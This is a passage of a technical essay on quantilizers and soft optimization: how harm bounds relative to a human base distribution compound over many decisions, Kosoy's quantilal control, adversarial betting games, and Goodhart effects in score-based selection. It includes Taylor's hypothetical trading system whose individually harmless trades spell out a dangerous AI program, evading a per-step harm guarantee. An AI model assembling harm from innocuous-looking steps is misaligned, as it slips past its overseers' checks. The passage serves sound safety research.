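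The safety bound depends more on how rare a solution was than on whether it is strictly new. As Yue and colleagues note, even random text would eventually contain a correct answer. If training only makes reliable what the base model finds within 256 attempts, a multiplier of a few hundred could be enough, although the trained model's actual multiplier may be higher. The Manufactoria model's success rate rose from at most 1 in 4,300 to nearly 100%, so its multiplier relative to the base model must be at least about 4,300. The base model's safety record can guarantee less as training gets better at finding rare solutions.

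Other experiments suggest that training can extend skills a model already has but seldom gives it a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the Countdown game, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained only by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and build expressions with structures absent from their training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could already chain two calculations learned through training to chain three to five. Training did not help a model that could do the separate calculations but had seen no examples of chaining, although another study had found that models can learn to combine skills without such examples.

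*OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate math skills but near-zero accuracy on most problems that required a different strategy. Sun and colleagues also found that problems that need an unconventional approach remained the hardest, even after successful training. They conclude that the outcome depends on the reward, the training data and the difficulty of the task.

### Solutions that people have not found

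Training and search can also find solutions that people have not found, as self-play did in Go, without limiting how far the system departs from human behavior. Suppose a system reliably proves a theorem that a thousand experts have independently tried and failed to prove. By the rule of three, those failures show only that the probability of success under human behavior is below about 0.3 percent, so the system multiplies that probability by at least a few hundred, and the true figure could be in the billions. The size of the multiplier hardly matters here, because a program can check each logical step without knowing how likely a person was to write the proof, and an unusual proof does no harm just by being written down.

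## Long tasks and guarantees that cover fewer kinds of harm

A designer knows in advance that a written proof is harmless. For most tasks the designer knows less, but may still know something about where harm can come from. The cost bound doesn't use this knowledge, because it holds for every possible cost function. A guarantee that covered fewer cost functions could keep the human base distribution and still allow much larger departures from it. Such a guarantee is most needed for long tasks, where the ordinary bound weakens fastest.

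### Many decisions in a row

Suppose a system quantilizes each of T separate decisions at the same q. Each decision can make an action 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of actions can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, the multiplier is ten billion. To keep the multiplier to a million over 100 decisions, q would have to be about 0.87, and the system could discard only the worst 13 percent of its options each time. MIRI listed repeated games among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers when it announced the design.

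The alternative is to treat the whole sequence as one action. Taylor compared the two approaches in a game in which a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 12.5 percent.

A quantilizer over pairs keeps those that add up to at least 1.5. They make up an eighth of all pairs, so each becomes 8 times as likely, and the expected cost can grow by at most a factor of 8. A quantilizer that selects each number separately keeps only numbers above 0.875, so every pair it produces falls in a square that contains 1/64 of all pairs. If all the harm comes from that square, the expected cost is 64 times the base distribution's.

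The last column of the table gives the limit when harm is *additive*, meaning that the total is the sum of the harm each number does on its own.

| Policy | Average score | Largest increase in any harm | Largest increase in additive harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top eighth of pairs | 1.667 | 8 | 4 |
| Top eighth of each number | 1.875 | 64 | 8 |
| Top 64th of pairs | 1.882 | 64 | 11.3 |

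Selecting pairs scores slightly better than selecting numbers separately at the same multiplier of 64, as the optimality proof requires. But selecting whole sequences gains little when the task is long. With 100 numbers instead of two, the base scores 50 on average, the top eighth of sequences scores about 55, and even the top millionth scores only about 64. Selecting each number from its own top eighth scores about 94, but the multiplier is then 8¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰.

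A system that selects whole sequences can still choose its actions one at a time. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes drawing the first action from the distribution over complete plans, then drawing each later action given the ones before it. In the two-number game, a first number of 0.6 requires a second of at least 0.9, while 0.95 allows anything from 0.55 up. This gives the same distribution as the quantilizer over pairs, with the same multiplier of 8.

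One commenter doubted that a real system could split a distribution over plans into steps without approximating. Small errors would compound. If the chosen action is 5 percent too likely at each of 100 steps, the whole plan can become 131 times as likely as intended.

### When harm adds up over the steps

If each decision causes its own hidden harm and the total harm is the sum, the 1/q factor does not compound across decisions. Quantilizing each decision multiplies its expected harm by at most 1/q, so the expected total also increases by at most that factor, however many decisions there are.

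Quantilizing each step separately can give a strong bound even when the solution is rare. Suppose a chemist makes a drug in 20 steps. Each step has two sensible options, the chemist picks either one half the time, and only one sequence of choices works, so the chemist succeeds about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). A system that quantilizes each step at q = 0.5 makes the drug every time, provided the score ranks the right option first at every step. The successful sequence becomes about a million times as likely, but if all the harm comes from spills and fires at individual steps, the system's expected harm is at most twice the chemist's.

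This is consistent with the s/p minimum, which holds for the multiplier on whole sequences. For expected harm, that minimum comes from a cost function that assigns 1 to every solution and 0 to everything else. Under this function, the chemist's expected cost is p and the system's is its success rate, s. A weaker guarantee can limit the increase in expected harm to less than s/p-fold only if it doesn't cover this function. A guarantee limited to additive costs excludes it, because any cost assigned to a step in the successful sequence also applies to the many failed sequences that share the step.

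The designer therefore has to assume that the finished molecule does no harm of its own. This assumption is reasonable for laboratory accidents but not for the drug's effect on patients, because a molecule's toxicity depends on its whole structure. If harm can come from a combination of two steps, such as using two chemicals that react with each other, the limit for quantilizing each step separately is a factor of 4. For combinations of k steps, the limit is 2ᵏ, which is again about a million when k is 20.

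Taylor gave an extreme example of harm that comes only from a combination of actions. A trading system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a program after a million minutes. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each trade is still at most twice as likely as under the coin toss, so by the additive guarantee the system is at most twice as harmful as random trading. But the full sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under random trading.

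A system that quantilized each trade separately by its profit would write this program only by an extraordinary coincidence. Taylor pointed out that the additive guarantee also permits a system that writes it on purpose. She thought separate quantilizing was usually safe, and asked whether some intermediate assumption about harm would allow separate quantilizing but rule out the program. Limiting the number of decisions that can combine to cause harm does not work, because the program needs nearly all of its bits.

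The example of the computer that runs the file is contrived, but harm from combinations of steps is common in ordinary work. A programmer can make a hundred small changes that each look harmless and together open a security hole. If nobody has tried a sequence before, a good record for each step is no evidence that the whole sequence is safe.

### Quantilal control

In most long tasks, each decision changes the situation for the next one. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to *finite Markov decision processes*, the standard model of such tasks. At every step, the system is in one of a finite number of states, collects that state's reward and picks an action. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy assumes that the hidden harm has the same form as the reward. Each state has a fixed penalty of zero or more, and the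 penalties add up over time, with later steps counting for less.

Compare the share of time a policy spends in each state with the share that a trusted reference policy spends there, weighting the steps in the same way. Let m be the largest factor by which the policy has increased any state's share. If the reference policy's average penalty is at most k, the policy's guaranteed value is

expected reward − mk.

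This is the earlier single-decision formula, with states in place of actions. For example, if a robot spends 1 percent of its time beside a fragile shelf under human control and 5 percent under the new policy, m is at least 5. Kosoy calls the policy with the best guarantee *quantilal*.

Like an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy can always be chosen to depend only on the current state and the time. If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, it can depend on the state alone. But it may have to randomize, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. It also can't be described simply as a top fraction of anything, because the rules of the environment limit how a policy can divide its time among states.

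Finding such a policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization. Kosoy first showed how to approximate one, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) then gave an exact method that uses linear programming. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time the system spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to one, be consistent with the rules for moving between states, and be zero in any state that the reference policy never visits. For each remaining state, the guaranteed value cannot exceed the expected reward minus k times the ratio of that state's share to its share under the reference policy. The program maximizes the guaranteed value, and the resulting shares give the probability of each action in each state.

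The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem's description, but that description lists every state, and a situation with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states. The method also requires knowing the rules of the environment and the reference policy's behavior. Kosoy planned to extend it to systems that have to learn these.

Everitt and colleagues use a related idea in their quantilizer for environments where an agent can't stay in one good state. The agent picks among routes in proportion to the number of high-reward states on each. On average, it spends equal time in every high-reward state, so it spends no more than a proportional share of its time in corrupt states.

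How much harm Kosoy's guarantee covers depends on what counts as a state. If the share trader's state is only the current price, no penalty can depend on the program in the file, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm from that program. If the state includes the file, a system that writes the dangerous program has an astronomically large m. The same choice arises when solutions are rare. A task that rewards only a finished drug needs a state that records success, and people reach that state once in a million attempts, so a reliable policy again has an m of about a million. The guarantee stays strong only when a system can do the task well by spending somewhat more time in states that people already visit fairly often.

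### Protecting only part of the world

Another approach is to ask for low impact only in a restricted domain and allow large effects elsewhere. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper suggests this approach, called "targeted impact", as a way to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. For instance, a system that cures cancer must have a large effect on cancer, but perhaps not on the financial system.

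Jermyn could not see what targeted impact changes. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the argument for it ends in the same condition as the argument for ordinary quantilizing, so it seems to lead to the same algorithm. Jermyn suspected a misunderstanding and asked readers to explain.

The doubt is justified if every action might affect the protected domain, because the optimality proof then applies unchanged. Narrowing the domain changes which harms the theorem covers but not the multiplier.

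The multiplier falls if the designer knows that many actions have the same effect on the protected domain. Suppose harm depends only on the chemist's equipment, not on the molecule, and the chemist uses a sealed vessel in 90 percent of attempts and an open one in the rest. A system that always makes the one-in-a-million molecule in a sealed vessel raises the probability of a sealed vessel from 0.9 to 1, so its expected harm is at most 1.11 times the chemist's, however rare the molecule is.

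This could work for making and testing a new molecule inside a container that would hold anything a chemist might plausibly produce. Engineers can test the container without having seen the molecule. It does not work once a patient takes the drug, because harm then depends on the same property that makes the molecule unusual.

### Harms that a program can learn to recognize

When Taylor introduced the cost bound, a commenter pointed out that finding an action that meets it could be intractable when q is small. It was also unclear how to train a system to meet the bound, since nobody can write down the hidden cost. The commenter suggested guarding only against cost functions that a program can compute efficiently and learn. Developers could then train two systems together, one to choose actions and one to search for a cost function on which the first does badly. This would resemble existing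 methods for learning from demonstrations.

Taylor replied that when q is not too small, it is enough to draw many samples and score them. She also proposed a game in which one system acts and another bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. The commenter had been thinking of cases where drawing 1/q samples is too slow and the AI has to search for its action. They had the betting game in mind, but noted that it too protects only against learnable cost functions.

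To see why, suppose the second system sees AI and human actions equally often. It can bet that an action came from the AI, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing m points if it is wrong. Betting whenever an action has some property gains points on average if the AI's actions have that property more than m times as often as human actions do. If the second system can't find any strategy that gains points on average, then the AI causes each harm the system could have learned to recognize at most m times as often as people do.

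For rare solutions, this makes the guarantee easier to train for but no stronger. The program that scores the task can usually recognize a solution, so the second system can learn the property "solves the task". Betting on that property gains s − mp on average, up to a constant factor, which is positive unless m is at least s/p. The designer could hide whether an action solves the task and show the second system only the action's side effects, but would then need to know which effects can do harm, as with the sealed vessel.

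The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that no efficient program can detect. These might include a molecule that causes disease decades later, or the share trader's program if nobody can tell what it does before running it. To check odds of a million to one, the second system needs millions of human examples.

Training is also a practical obstacle. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

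### Setting q from the accuracy of the score

Gillen objects that designers can't choose q by limiting harm directly, because they know neither the cost function nor how much harm is too much. They can instead measure how accurate the score is on ordinary human plans and use that to decide how far to optimize.

Gillen's system gives each plan a probability distribution over its possible true values, from 0 to 1, instead of a single score. People judge the value of some human plans that the system did not train on. If the distributions give high probability to the judged values, statistical theory provides a *generalization bound*, a limit on the average error over plans of the same kind. Quantilizing can multiply that limit by at most 1/q. The system picks the policy with the best worst case across all assignments of true values consistent with the limit. It can optimize harder when the distributions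 are more accurate.

This narrows the guarantee from any possible harm to any harm that fits the measured error, as Taylor's result on average error did. In Taylor's result, the best policy is always a quantilizer. Gillen instead measures error by the logarithm of the probability given to the true value, and in some of the toy examples the best policy discards the highest-ranked plans because their estimates are too uncertain.

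For tiny q, the required accuracy is extreme. Suppose the distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, and they describe human plans correctly. The average squared error on human plans is then 0.0001. At q = 0.1, the typical error on the selected plans is at most about 0.03, which is still a useful bound. At q = 0.000001, the bound rises to 10, which rules nothing out because the scale runs only from 0 to 1. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would require a standard deviation of 0.0001, so people would have to judge the value of plans to four decimal places.

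Generalization bounds can also be loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when the true rate is about 1.8 percent. A designer relying on a limit nine times too high has to be more cautious than necessary, and a task with rare solutions doesn't allow that extra caution.

The approach also needs a measure of accuracy that is sensitive to rare mistakes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as vectors, measures the angle between them, and studies how true performance changes with "optimization pressure", which rises as the policy becomes less random. The angle is a sensible summary of overall agreement, but one serious error barely affects it. If two rewards assign +1 or −1 to each of a million states and disagree about only one, the angle between them is about 0.1 degrees.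 A policy optimized to reach that state can still get the worst possible true reward.

Gillen hopes that a system can generalize its uncertainty more easily than it can generalize human values. It could follow a simple rule, such as being less certain about situations that differ more from the training data. The system would then avoid strange outcomes without anyone listing them. This is a plausible way to make an assistant cautious on familiar work, and Gillen wants to use such an assistant for alignment research. But an unprecedented solution also differs from the training data, so the same rule would make the system discard it.

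A commenter on Gillen's post worried that developers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization, and would discover only afterward that they had gone too far. Gillen agreed, but thought a q derived from measured accuracy would be a little less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. Another commenter pointed out that nearly every method of restraining a policy is optimal under some assumption about the worst case. Justifying a method therefore requires arguing that its assumption matches the problem people want solved. There will seldom be enough judged examples to make that argument for human solutions at the one-in-a-million level, and there are none for an action with a base probability of zero.

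### Removing the very top of the ranking

Altair's proposal to choose between the 90th and 99th percentiles reduces protection only slightly. The system keeps 9 percent of the base distribution, so its multiplier is about 11, compared with 10 for the whole top tenth. Whether the change helps depends on what is in the top 1 percent.

In a discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter was skeptical of a similar proposal, to draw from the 85th to the 95th percentile. The commenter considered Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of the original work, and the policy that is optimal under that theorem includes the highest-scoring actions. Excluding those actions can improve the worst case only if the designer has some reason to think the score is less reliable for them.

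Gillen gave Altair one such reason. If the score equals true quality plus an error, a designer who knows both distributions can calculate which percentile has the highest expected quality. The system should then always take the action at that percentile instead of randomizing. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* describes a 2023 project at the AI Safety Camp, a research program, in which Gillen's team studied variations on the quantilizer.

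Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 999 outputs in 1,000, the score equals the true quality, and for the other one, it is a random number between 0 and 10. The table shows what a high score implies about true quality under these assumptions.

| Score | Share of outputs with a correct score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 2.9 |
| 3.45 | 91% | 3.1 |
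| 4 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.1 |

The best choice is an output that scores about 3.45, near the 99.9th percentile. Maximizing the score would select an output that scores close to 10 and has an expected quality of zero. Drawing at random from the outputs that score between 3.4 and 3.5 is almost as good as always taking the best one, and it keeps the multiplier just below 9,000. Always taking the same output could have a far higher multiplier, so its safety would depend entirely on the designer's assumptions about the errors.

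Gillen warns that the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to mistakes in those assumptions. If errors in this example are ten times as common as the designer believes, outputs that score 3.45 have an expected quality of only about 1.75. The best choice would have been outputs that score about 2.85, which have an expected quality of 2.5.

A designer who wants one-in-a-million quality has to go further up the ranking. In this example, the top millionth of true quality begins at a score of about 4.75, where only 5 percent of the scores are correct. For half of them to be correct, errors could occur in at most one of every 20,000 outputs.

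A cutoff that discards the highest-scoring attempts would remove harmful shortcuts and keep rare solutions if the shortcuts scored higher than the solutions and were even rarer. Suppose the top ten-millionth of the chemist's attempts are all shortcuts and the next nine ten-millionths are all working drugs. Removing that top ten-millionth eliminates the harm and raises the multiplier only from 1 million to about 1.1 million. But the designer can place the cutoff only by knowing where the shortcuts stop and the solutions begin, and if nobody has solved the task, there are no known solutions to locate in the ranking.
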